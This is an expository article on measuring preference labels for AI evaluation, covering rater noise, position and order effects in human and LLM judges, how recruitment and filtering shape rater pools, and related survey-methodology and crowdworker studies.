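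Researchers in marketing and transport, who infer what people value from what they choose, call this the problem of *scale*. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere were studying it by 1993. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the weight a model assigns to a feature such as price is how much people care about the feature multiplied by a scale factor, which shrinks as their choices become noisier. Researchers can estimate only the product from the data. A group that chooses more erratically therefore gets smaller weights for every feature, even if its members want the same things as other groups.

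If two groups of raters differ only in noise, all the weights in one group are the same multiple of the weights in the other, which can be checked. If the novices differed from the experts only in being four times as noisy, they would have a quarter of the experts' discrimination and a quarter of their order shift, 0.1 instead of 0.4. Their order effect on equal pairs would then be 5 points. The novices in the example have an effect of 19.7 points, so noise alone cannot explain their behaviour.

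Choice modellers disagree about how far scale can explain differences between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes the view that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes arises because some people choose more randomly than others, and it proposes a model that allows both taste and randomness to vary. Hess and Rose reply that no such model can separate the two when both vary randomly from person to person. In their view, these models fit better because they use more flexible statistical distributions. Their objection doesn't apply when scale depends on a measured variable, such as the rater's pool, though they warn that unmeasured differences in taste can still distort the result.

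For preference labels, that warning concerns the quality gap d, which is the same for everyone in the model. Suppose experts want accuracy and novices want a friendly tone. If the quality scores come mainly from the experts' choices, the novices' choices will match them only loosely, and the novices will get a low s even if each of them is perfectly consistent. A low s can therefore mean either noise or different preferences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* accordingly treats discrimination as agreement with the model's learned ranking, not as a measure of correctness.

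### What balanced order removes and leaves

The standard protection against order effects is *balanced order*, in which each answer comes first as often as second. It removes the advantage of position in the sense that two equally good answers each win half the time, but it doesn't restore the log-odds that raters would have without an order shift. The next table shows three pools whose true value of s × d is 1.

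| Order shift b | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 64.6% | 72.4% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 65.1% | 0.62 |

With b = 1.5, putting the better answer first raises its share by 19 points and putting it second lowers it by 35, so the two changes don't cancel. These raters are very susceptible to position but discriminate as well as raters without an order shift. A developer who sees only the average of 65.1% would conclude that they discriminate about 60% as well. With b = 0.4, the apparent loss of discrimination is only 4%, so a modest order effect does little harm here.

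Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the loss. Let D be the order effect on equally good answers, written as a fraction. For pairs close in quality, balancing the order multiplies the apparent discrimination by about 1 − D². When b is 1.5, D is 0.635 and the factor is 0.60. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, and its apparent discrimination is 36% of the true value. The cause is a general property of logistic models called *non-collapsibility*. Averaging over one influence on a choice can change the estimated strength of another, even when the two are unrelated.

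The researchers tested the formula on language models that judged pairs of answers. They estimated each judge's order shift on one set of questions, then estimated its discrimination on other questions, once with a position term and once without. Of the 15 judges with usable results, 14 had higher estimated discrimination with the position term, though the increase was statistically clear for only six. For Llama-4-Scout, the estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The ratio of the two estimates closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

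That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. When every pair appears in both orders and the quality gaps are small, the ratio is close to 1 − D² by simple algebra, whatever the judges choose. A more convincing result is that adding a position term reduced prediction error on unseen questions by 14% to 23% across four datasets. The term also changed some conclusions. Without it, the model ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4 on the MT-Bench dataset. Adding it put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

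Adding a position term does not help with every judge, because when the content almost never changes a judge's choices, those choices give very little evidence of how well the judge discriminates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. It ranked 17th of 18 judges for discrimination when Liu and colleagues left out the position term, and in their test on separate questions, its estimated discrimination was zero even with the term included.

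A developer can avoid this loss for a judge like Llama-4-Scout by recording which answer came first. For the pool with b = 1.5, the log-odds are 2.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, which average to the correct value of 1. The error comes from averaging the percentages before converting them to log-odds.

Even this method fails if raters within a pool have opposite shifts. Suppose half the pool has b = 1.5 and the other half b = −1.5. The better answer then wins 65.1% of the time in either position, which is a log-odds of 0.62, so the pool looks like a group of weak discriminators with no order effect. Detecting the shifts would take repeated judgments from the same people.

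A developer can make a language model's measured preference disappear and reappear by changing its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. For a one-word verdict, temperature divides the log-odds, so lowering it enlarges s and b by the same factor and leaves b/s unchanged. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models which of two colours was better for a child's room, using four pairs of colours for each model. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time, so averaging over both orders made every pair look like a tie. At temperature 1, the models showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve pairs. They had these preferences at temperature 0 too, but the averages hid them because position affected the models' choices more than colour did.

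### When the shift depends on how good the answers are

So far, b has been constant for each rater, whatever the answers. Models with a constant position term date back to at least 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026), and are still in use. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses one position term for all judges and adds a separate deviation for each judge. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, do the same for any change of presentation and also give each judge its own discrimination. These deviations are an interaction on the log-odds scale. Ba and colleagues' fitting method pulls the deviations towards zero, so it may understate real differences between judges.

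Yin and colleagues' main result contradicts the assumption of a constant shift. They sorted the colours into four quality tiers and showed each pair 50 times in each order. They also ran the experiment on a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of trials at temperature 1 in which each model chose the first colour.

| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
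| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

All four models favoured the first position for the best colours and the second for the worst. When the two colours in a pair are about equally good, GPT-4o-mini's order shift goes from +3.9 log-odds for the ideal colours to −1.3 for the harsh ones. Because the sign changes, no increasing transformation of the scale can make the shift constant. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot describe this pattern because it uses only the difference in quality between two options, not how good they both are.

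Each figure in the table comes from a single pair of colours, so it is hard to separate the effect of quality from other features of that pair. A second experiment, with résumés, is stronger because it covers four professions. The three smaller models chose the first candidate in 63% to 100% of trials with the best résumés, but chose the second almost every time with the weakest.

Evidence also suggests that the shift depends on the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested one model on comparisons from several political science studies. In one study the model favoured the second position by 3.6 points, and in another it favoured the first position by 0.3 points. Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating an identical request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of these reversals were not random. In the second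 study, shifts in opposite directions probably cancelled out.

Psychologists had already found this dependence on quality in people, although Yin and colleagues suggest that it is unique to language models. In *Beware how you compare*, Englund and Hellström (2013) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people read the names of two things and said which they preferred. They tended to prefer the first of two attractive things, such as an apple and a pear, and the second of two unattractive things, such as a headache and a stomach ache. Participants answered by choosing statements such as "apple I like more than pear", which make the first item the subject of the comparison. When Englund and Hellström replaced these statements with arrows, the pattern disappeared. It returned when they brought the statements back, even with one item above the other, so the effect came from the wording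 and not the left-right layout. In an older study with music, the direction was reversed, and people preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones.

Englund and Hellström explain such results with a *sensation-weighting* model. People judge each item against a reference level, roughly what they consider neutral, and one of the two items counts for more. In its simplest form, the order effect for two equally good items is

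order effect = k × (weight of first − weight of second) × (quality − reference level)

where k is a constant that sets the scale. With k = 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a reference level of 0, two items with a quality of +2 give the first one an advantage of 0.4. Two items with a quality of −2 give the second one the same advantage. Yin and colleagues propose a similar reference point as one possible explanation for their models' behaviour, but they could not see how it would explain their other finding, that some models favoured the middle of three options.

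Discrimination may not be constant either. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, asked people to compare a fixed duration with one that varied. People's sensitivity to changes in the varying duration tended to depend on whether it came first or second. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, s also needs a different value for each order.

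For rater pools, the reference level matters most. Suppose experts and novices both weight the first answer at 0.8 and the second at 0.6, but the experts have higher standards, with a reference level of 2 compared with 0 for the novices. Both groups compare two answers that each have a quality of 1. The novices consider both answers good, and their order effect is 0.2 × (1 − 0) = +0.2. The experts consider both answers poor, and their order effect is 0.2 × (1 − 2) = −0.2. Under the model, two pools can therefore have opposite order effects on the same answers just because one has higher standards. If both answers had a quality of 3, both effects would be positive.

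## How recruitment can select for susceptibility

Two pools of raters can also have different order effects because they recruit different kinds of people. Suppose a labelling platform attracts people who want quick money, and those people tend to read the first answer carefully and skim the second. The platform's pool will then have a larger order effect than the general population, even though joining the platform didn't change anyone's behaviour.

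### The covariance formula

The size of this difference depends on how each person's probability of joining, p, varies with susceptibility:

mean susceptibility in the pool = population mean + (covariance of p and susceptibility) / (mean of p)

The covariance is the average of p × susceptibility minus the average of p times the average susceptibility. It is positive if susceptible people are more likely to join, negative if they are less likely, and zero if susceptibility is unrelated to the chance of joining. Survey statisticians use the same formula for the bias in any average. *How Errors Cumulate* (Tourangeau, 2018), a lecture on survey error, adds a term for people who have no chance of taking part, such as those without internet access. Setting p to 0 for those people makes the term unnecessary.

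Suppose 70% of people have an order effect of 2 points and join with probability 0.1, while the other 30% have an order effect of 12 points and join with probability 0.3.

- population mean: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.0 points
- mean of p: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16
- average of p × order effect: 0.7 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.22
- covariance: 1.22 − 0.16 × 5.0 = 0.42
- pool mean: 5.0 + 0.42 / 0.16 = 7.6 points

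The more susceptible people make up 30% of the population but 56% of the pool. A second pool that people joined regardless of susceptibility would have an order effect of 5.0 points, so the interaction between pool and order would be 2.6 points. If the two probabilities of joining were swapped, the first pool's order effect would be 3.3 points.

Halving both probabilities leaves the pool mean at 7.6, because only their ratio matters. For the same reason, recruiting twice as many people in the same way doesn't help. Adding 0.2 to both probabilities lowers the pool mean to 6.2, because it brings the ratio closer to 1.

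A threefold difference in the probability of joining can come from smaller differences at each step of recruitment. People have to be online, sign up with a platform and accept a particular task. If susceptible people are 1.44 times as likely to pass each step, they are about three times as likely to pass all three. Tourangeau argues that errors build up in this way in volunteer web panels, because the same traits, such as age, education and engagement with the world, affect every step. In one comparison from around 2000, college graduates made up 49.5% of a volunteer panel's respondents and 30.5% of the population.

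The order effect in a dataset also depends on how many labels each person supplies. If the susceptible people in the example complete twice as many tasks as the others, the effect rises from 7.6 to 9.2 points. Differences in activity can be extreme. Tourangeau cites an estimate that 0.25% of the population completed 30% of all online surveys.

### Nonvoters who said they had voted

The formula doesn't show whether error-prone people are more likely to join. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, mostly by checking whether people who are hard to recruit also give worse answers. In one of the clearest cases they did, so the covariance between likelihood of joining and proneness to error was negative.

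Tourangeau, Groves and Redline (2010), in *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, surveyed people in Maryland whose voting records they already had, so they could separate the bias due to who responded from the bias due to false answers. They offered a random half of the sample $5. Tourangeau's lecture gives the results for voting in 2006.

| | Whole sample: voted | Respondents: voted | Respondents: said they voted | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias |
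|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43.7% | 57.0% | 76.0% | 13.3 points | 19.0 points |
| Offered $5 | 43.4% | 54.8% | 75.9% | 11.4 points | 21.1 points |
| Offered nothing | 44.0% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 17.0 points | 15.0 points |

Nonvoters were less likely to respond than voters (26% against 41%), and many who did respond claimed to have voted. Nonresponse bias and measurement bias therefore both inflated the turnout estimate, by a total of 32 points. The $5 incentive raised the response rate from 23% to 44% and brought in more nonvoters, which cut the nonresponse bias by 5.6 points. But the measurement bias rose by 6.1 points, so the total hardly changed.

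Part of that rise comes from the extra nonvoters in the paid group, because only nonvoters can falsely claim to have voted. If all voters answered truthfully, 38% of the nonvoters in the unpaid group and 47% of those in the paid group made a false claim. Had the rate stayed at 38%, the extra nonvoters would have added only about 2.4 points. The rest could be because the money attracted nonvoters who were more inclined to make false claims, or it could be chance, since the two groups contained only about 120 and 270 nonvoters.

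In the formula, susceptibility is the tendency to falsely claim to have voted, and people with this tendency were less likely to take part. If the missing nonvoters had taken part and answered like the others, the measurement bias in the whole sample would have been about 25 points instead of 19. A developer who raises the pay for labelling could face the same trade-off, because the new pool may better represent the public's tastes but react more strongly to how outputs are presented.

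*The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, a study of US income data linked to official records, also suggests that recruiting more people can be the wrong priority. It finds that most of the bias comes from respondents who fail to report income they received, not from people who don't respond.

### Why reluctance and error might go together

One view is that there should be no general link between people's willingness to take part in a study and the mistakes they make in answering, because taking part depends mostly on motivation, while mistakes depend mostly on memory and understanding. Researchers who do expect a link have proposed many reasons for it. Tourangeau lists nine, including a general willingness to cooperate, interest in the topic, and resentment at being pressed to take part, and jokes that there may be too many theories for the findings.

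*When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality* (Olson, Feng and Witt, 2008) sorts the explanations into three models. In the *common cause* model, one trait affects both participation and accuracy. Someone with little motivation may ignore most invitations and rush through the surveys they do accept. In the *true value* model, the cause is the thing the survey measures, as with voting in Maryland. In the *measurement process* model, the effort to recruit people changes how they answer, for example because researchers switch from a postal form to the telephone.

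The models imply different fixes for preference labels. If people in a hurry are more likely both to join and to skim, the developer needs to recruit differently or pay raters to take care. If a labelling company falls behind schedule and opens the task to phone users, the late recruits' larger order effect may come from the small screen, in which case giving them a desktop layout would remove it.

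Interest in the topic could plausibly affect both who becomes a rater of AI outputs and how they react to presentation. *The presentation of a web survey, nonresponse and measurement error* describes an experiment with contributors to the World Wildlife Fund. Respondents were much more likely to report having gone bird-watching when the researchers said the survey was about birds than when they said it was about the design of shopping malls. The description presumably attracted bird-watchers. An advertisement for a job checking AI answers might similarly attract people who like AI.

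A survey's stated topic can change who takes part without changing how accurately they answer. In the Maryland study, invitations described the survey as being about politics to half the sample and about health to the other half. Nonresponse bias was 15.9 points with the political description and 10.8 with the health description, an only marginally significant difference. Measurement bias was about 19 points in both groups.

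The wider evidence is mixed. Olson and colleagues reviewed 44 articles and found that people who were harder to recruit skipped more questions. In the studies that gave results for individual questions, their odds of skipping one were about 2.4 times as high. The reviewers suspect that this figure is too large, because researchers tended to report the questions that showed a difference. The gap was no larger for burdensome or sensitive questions, where a lack of motivation should matter most.

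Whether reluctant respondents gave less accurate answers depended on how researchers defined reluctance. People who needed several reminders were usually less accurate, but for people who first refused and later agreed, only one of 14 comparisons showed a significant difference. Nine of the 14 come from Olson and Kennedy (2006), who checked the answers of University of Maryland alumni against the university's records.

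Only one study in the review looked at the order of answer options. It found no significant difference between initial refusers and other respondents in how often they favoured the first or last option. This is the closest analogue to an order effect in preference labels, but a single null result gives little indication of how large a difference the study could have missed.

Hox, De Leeuw and Chang (2012), in *Nonresponse versus measurement error*, also found no systematic difference in reliability or validity between the answers of people who responded to the first round of a postal survey and those who responded later. By contrast, Peytchev, Peytcheva and Groves found in *Measurement Error, Unit Nonresponse, and Self-Reports of Abortion Experiences* that people who were less likely to take part also underreported abortions more. They attribute both the reluctance and the underreporting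 to stigma. The strongest links between reluctance to take part and inaccurate answers therefore concern embarrassing facts, and people are rarely embarrassed to say which of two chatbot answers is better.

### A direct test of the interaction

Most of these studies compare the accuracy of different people without varying the presentation. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) is more relevant to rater pools because it used surveys that had randomly assigned people to one of two formats.

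The surveys contained questions such as "Have you ever held a part-time job?", where a yes led to follow-up questions. In one format, the follow-up questions came immediately after each yes, so people could learn that saying no made the survey shorter. In the other, all the yes-or-no questions came first, so people could not learn this. The first format produced fewer yes answers, which is a presentation effect.

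Bach and colleagues had data on both respondents and nonrespondents, which they used to estimate each person's probability of responding. They compared the quarter of respondents with the highest probability to the quarter with the lowest. The table shows the change in yes answers when the further questions came immediately.

| Survey | Willing respondents | Reluctant respondents | Difference, with 95% margin |
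|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | −5.5 points | −7.2 points | −1.8 ± 3.1 |
| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | −6.4 points | −7.2 points | −0.9 ± 3.1 |
| US, in person | −3.0 points | −3.2 points | −0.2 ± 10.6 |
| Germany, by telephone | −3.3 points | −2.9 points | +0.4 ± 4.4 |

None of the four interactions is statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide. In the first row, the effect among reluctant respondents could be almost twice the effect among willing ones. When Bach and colleagues compared only the most and least willing tenths of respondents, the least willing misreported more in both Dutch waves but not in the other two surveys.

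They suggest that an interviewer's presence may have led reluctant people to answer more carefully in the American and German surveys. If so, the web results are the better guide to crowdwork, which has no interviewer. They also note that the people most inclined to avoid effort may never have taken part. A labelling platform that pays by the task could attract these people, so the small differences in the table may not apply there.

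Moving raters to a new format, such as a different screen, can also change who finishes. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* (2011) reports on a survey that began by telephone and then moved some people to a website or an automated telephone system. Both let people answer sensitive questions without an interviewer, which was meant to make their answers more accurate. But some people dropped out during the switch, and for some questions the resulting bias cancelled the gain in accuracy.

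### Crowdworkers who trusted the AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of people who check AI output, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to look at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value "according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

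Beck and colleagues asked 3,187 people on Prolific, chosen to match the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity, six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they invited the same people to the emissions task without mentioning that it was connected to the survey. Only 1,230 (39%) completed the task, so the researchers recruited the remaining workers from Prolific without giving them the attitude survey.

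They also randomly varied three features of the task. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. Only the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones, counted towards the results.

Having to type in a value made workers mark fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and accuracy stayed about the same. The first three suggestions and the bonus had no clear effect.

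Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptical workers rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent on the task and the experimental conditions.

The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on the mix of suggestions. Four of the seven were wrong, so rejecting everything would score higher than accepting everything. For example, if sceptics caught 70% of errors and wrongly rejected 25% of correct suggestions, while favourable workers caught 60% and wrongly rejected 20%, the sceptics would score 72% on this task and the favourable workers 69%. If only a tenth of the suggestions were wrong, the sceptics would score 74.5% and the favourable workers 78%. In signal detection terms, the sceptics may have had a different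 criterion for accepting suggestions rather than a better ability to tell wrong suggestions from correct ones.

The workers who had not taken the attitude survey resembled those favourable to AI in their accuracy and their rate of missed errors. Beck and colleagues note that developers would normally recruit workers like these, since labelling projects rarely begin with an attitude survey. Ordinary recruitment may therefore produce a pool that trusts AI more than the public does.

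Other explanations are possible because nobody measured these workers' attitudes. Answering questions about AI could have made the first group more critical, even a week later. The 39% who came back may also have been more conscientious than the rest. Randomly choosing who takes the survey before the task, and asking everyone else about their attitudes afterwards, would help separate these possibilities.

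The experiment also cannot separate trust in AI from carelessness. Every worker saw a suggestion attributed to AI, so a worker who missed errors could have trusted the AI or accepted whatever was on the screen. Adjusting for time spent makes carelessness a slightly less likely explanation, but time is a crude measure of care. A better test would attribute the same suggestions to a human for half the workers. If workers favourable to AI missed more errors only when the suggestions were attributed to AI, they would be susceptible to that framing.

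For the same reason, the study shows only a difference between raters under one kind of presentation, not an interaction between rater and presentation. Beck and colleagues tested interactions among their three experimental conditions and found nothing that changed their conclusions, but they did not report whether, for example, having to type in a value affected favourable workers more than sceptics. All the raters were crowdworkers, so the study does not show whether experts would behave the same way.

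### Removing raters who favour one side

A developer can also select on susceptibility after recruitment, by removing raters who seem to react to position. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, a study of programs that expand a short request into detailed instructions for a video generator. Sixty experts each judged about 80 pairs of outputs, rating each pair separately on faithfulness to the request, consistency and creative direction. The researchers tested every expert for a significant preference for the left or right side and discarded all judgments from those who had one.

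Programs were randomly assigned to sides in every comparison, so the main danger was that position bias would make real differences between them look smaller. Shao and colleagues do not report which test they used, where they set the threshold or how many experts they excluded.

How well such a filter works depends largely on the number of judgments. A rater with an order effect of 20 points picks the favoured side 60% of the time when sides are assigned at random. The next table shows how often an exact binomial test at the usual 5% level would exclude different raters, ignoring ties.

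| Choices per rater | No order effect | 20-point order effect | 40-point order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 4% | 13% | 42% |
| 80 | 3% | 37% | 94% |
| 300 | 4% | 93% | almost 100% |

With 80 choices per rater, the test would wrongly exclude about two of 60 unbiased experts and keep almost two thirds of experts with a 20-point order effect. With 10 choices each, it would keep nearly everyone. When some people rate much more than others, the test mainly removes the biased raters who rated the most and keeps equally biased raters who rated only a little.

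Counting several verdicts on one pair as independent makes false exclusions much more common. Suppose an unbiased expert judges 80 pairs on three criteria and, within each pair, always prefers the same output on all three. This gives 240 verdicts but only 80 independent choices. A test that treats all 240 verdicts as independent would exclude about 22% of such experts, or about 13 out of 60.

A filter can also change the mix of preferences in a pool, because the covariance formula applies to staying in a pool as well as to joining it. If 40% of raters prefer short answers, and the filter excludes 30% of them but only 5% of the others, the share who prefer short answers falls to 33%. The remaining raters are less susceptible to position, but they represent the original group less well. Reporting who was excluded would let readers judge how much less representative the pool became. *XPASS-Vis*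 (2026), a dataset of image and video ratings, at least gives the totals. Its filters for inconsistent and very fast raters reduced the number of annotators from 145 to 129 and removed 12% of the responses.

The filter can also hide part of an order effect. In the earlier example, the pool had an average order effect of 7.6 points, with 56% of its members at 12 points and the rest at 2. If everyone makes 80 choices, the filter excludes about 10% of the pool. The remaining raters' true average is 7.3 points, but their existing labels show an effect of only about 5.6 because the filter removed the people whose choices happened to be most lopsided. New labels from the remaining raters would show the full 7.3 points.

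Something similar happened with an AI model that checked answers to questions about videos. *Selecting or Solving* (2026) describes a filter that removed 22% to 63% of the model's responses. The model had a real preference for the option labelled "A" in the full data, but this preference was not visible in the retained responses. The correct answer was "A" about equally often in the removed and retained responses, and the removed questions were not clearly harder. The filter had mostly selected on the model's bias. A developer can avoid this mistake by using one batch of labels to decide which raters to exclude and a later batch to measure the order effect among those who remain.

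## Experiments with raters of machine-written text

Measuring an interaction between rater pool and presentation requires results from at least two pools, each under the same two or more presentations. Many experiments with machine-written text lack at least one of these four combinations. Beck and colleagues, for example, attributed every suggestion to AI, so they had no results for suggestions attributed to another source. Results from three combinations can show that two pools differ under one presentation and that presentation matters in one pool, but not whether it matters equally in both.

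### Stories alone and side by side

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how crowdworkers and English teachers rated stories. Each of 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum had one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories were grammatical but often drifted from the prompt. Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

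Some crowdworkers rated only human stories or only GPT-2 stories, one at a time. Others saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. Three teachers rated all 400 stories one at a time. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored than the GPT-2 stories. The first column has ranges because Karpinska and colleagues ran the human-only task on three days, with new workers each time.

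| | Crowd, one at a time | Crowd, side by side | Teachers, one at a time | Teachers, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 | not tested |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 | not tested |
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 | not tested |

The side-by-side view widened the crowd's gap on relevance by 0.52 to 0.77 points, to 0.79, mostly because the score of the GPT-2 stories fell from 3.44 to 2.70. The teachers had a gap of 1.28 without this view and were never tested with it, so it is unclear whether there is an interaction between rater group and view. If the view had widened the teachers' gap as much as the crowd's, their gap would have reached 1.80 to 2.05, and the interaction would be zero. If it had left their gap at 1.28, the interaction would be −0.52 to −0.77. The teachers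 said afterwards that seeing the two kinds of story together would have made scoring easier, so some effect is likely, but its size is unknown.

When rating stories one at a time, the teachers scored 200 human stories and then, a week later, 200 GPT-2 stories, so they could compare GPT-2's stories with the human ones from memory. They needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. Most crowdworkers rated only one or two stories, all of the same kind. Some of the difference between the pools may therefore come from the teachers' greater experience with the task and not from their being teachers.

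Each day's crowd workers were in effect a slightly different pool. Their average relevance score for the same human stories was 3.71 on two days and 3.46 on the third, a drop about as large as the human stories' biggest lead over GPT-2's. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story. The teachers' results were more stable. Three other teachers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar.

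When Karpinska and colleagues compare the teachers' scores for GPT-2's stories and human stories, they mistakenly quote the crowd's scores for the human stories. The teachers actually scored GPT-2's stories lower than the human ones by 0.90 points on relevance, 0.46 on likability, and only 0.09 on coherence.

### Which answer comes first

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had two groups of human raters compare pairs of answers shown in both orders. The study first circulated in 2023 and used the GPT-4 of that time to answer 40 everyday questions in six ways, ranging from correct answers to ones with major factual errors or bad grammar. Each type of answer had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. Pairing the resulting 12 kinds of answer in both orders for each question gives 5,280 comparisons.

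GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and a total of 377 crowdworkers judged all of these comparisons. Twenty experts judged ten each, for a sample of 200. "Expert" means someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge.

| Raters | Comparisons | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Order effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 5,280 | 45.9% | 44.8% | 9.3% | +1.1 points | 0.8 |
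| Experts | 200 | 35.5% | 44.5% | 20.0% | −9.0 points | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5,280 | 50.4% | 44.4% | 5.2% | +6.0 points | 4.5 |
| Claude 1.3 | 5,280 | 52.6% | 44.6% | 2.8% | +8.0 points | 5.9 |

The last column is the order effect divided by its standard error, which is calculated as if every choice were independent. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

Wu and Aji conclude that experts favour the second answer. The experts chose the first answer 71 times and the second 89 times. If position made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one sample in six. The difference between the experts' order effect and the crowd's is 10.1 points, with z = 1.6 and a 95% margin of 12.6 points. The data are therefore consistent with no difference between the groups and with a difference of more than 20 points.

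These figures still overstate the evidence, because each expert made ten judgments and some people may habitually lean towards one side. If the positions chosen by the same expert had a correlation of just 0.1, the experts' z would fall from 1.4 to 1.1. There is only weak evidence that experts favour the second answer, or that they differ from crowdworkers in this respect.

Wu and Aji describe the crowd workers both as almost unbiased and as clearly favouring the first answer, but only the first description fits the numbers. The workers discriminated poorly between good and bad answers, so even a modest shift caused by answer order would have been visible. Since the measured effect was near zero, their average shift must have been very small, though individual workers could have had opposite shifts that cancelled out.

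There is stronger evidence that presentation order affects crowdworkers and GPT-4 differently. Both judged every pair in both orders, and the order effect was 4.9 points larger for GPT-4 (z = 2.6).

Experts called a tie in 20% of comparisons and crowdworkers in 9%, a clear difference (z = 3.7 before allowing for repeated raters). Removing the tie option, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer2, would therefore force a choice on experts more often than on crowdworkers.

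### One overall question or three

Wu and Aji also used two rating forms. Raters picked the better answer overall on the first form, and judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately on the second. Both groups of human raters used both forms.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rescale log-odds. A 100-point lead equals 0.58 in log-odds, or an expected score of 64% if a tie counts as half a win. Each row of the table compares two kinds of answer, first on the overall question and then on the separate question most relevant to them.

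| Lead in Elo points | Crowd, overall | Crowd, separate | Experts, overall | Experts, separate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct over short correct (helpfulness) | 121 | 62 | 133 | 229 | +155 |
| Correct over major factual errors, both long (accuracy) | 66 | 26 | 270 | 217 | −13 |
| Correct over bad grammar, both long (language) | 76 | 45 | 54 | 117 | +94 |

On the overall question, crowdworkers and experts favoured long correct answers over short ones about equally (expected scores of 67% and 68%). When the question was only about helpfulness, the lead of long answers halved among crowdworkers (59%) and rose by about 70% among experts (79%). A developer who compared the pools only on the overall question would have concluded that they valued length equally. For factual errors, asking only about helpfulness reduced the lead by similar amounts in both pools (40 and 53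 points), so there was almost no interaction between rater pool and question.

One possible reason is that the new form changed how well raters told the answers apart. The crowd's ratings for the 12 kinds of answer spanned 170 points on the overall question but only 101 to 111 on the three separate questions. Answering three questions per comparison may have made the crowd workers less careful. The experts' ratings spanned 330 points on the overall question, 442 on helpfulness, 393 on accuracy and 251 on language. If this explanation is right, the form affected the experts' attention differently from the crowd's, and the interaction is weak evidence of how much either group values length.

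The wording of the question could also explain part of the change. Helpfulness is narrower than overall quality, and Wu and Aji suggest that people associate it with detail. The experts might have cared about accuracy when rating overall quality and given length more weight when rating helpfulness alone.

A third possibility is that the interaction arose by chance. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' 200 comparisons. If the experts judged a similar number on the second form, a rough calculation gives the 155-point interaction a standard error of 85 to 90 points, so z is about 1.8. Picking out the largest of several differences also exaggerates its size. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more experts, but it does not establish the interaction.

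### Expertise and context in translation

Research on machine translation has the same gap, and the combination of raters and presentation affected a prominent claim in that field. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Their system met this definition when bilingual crowdworkers scored isolated sentences from 0 to 100. Two groups of researchers then tested whether the result depended on who the raters were and how much text they saw.

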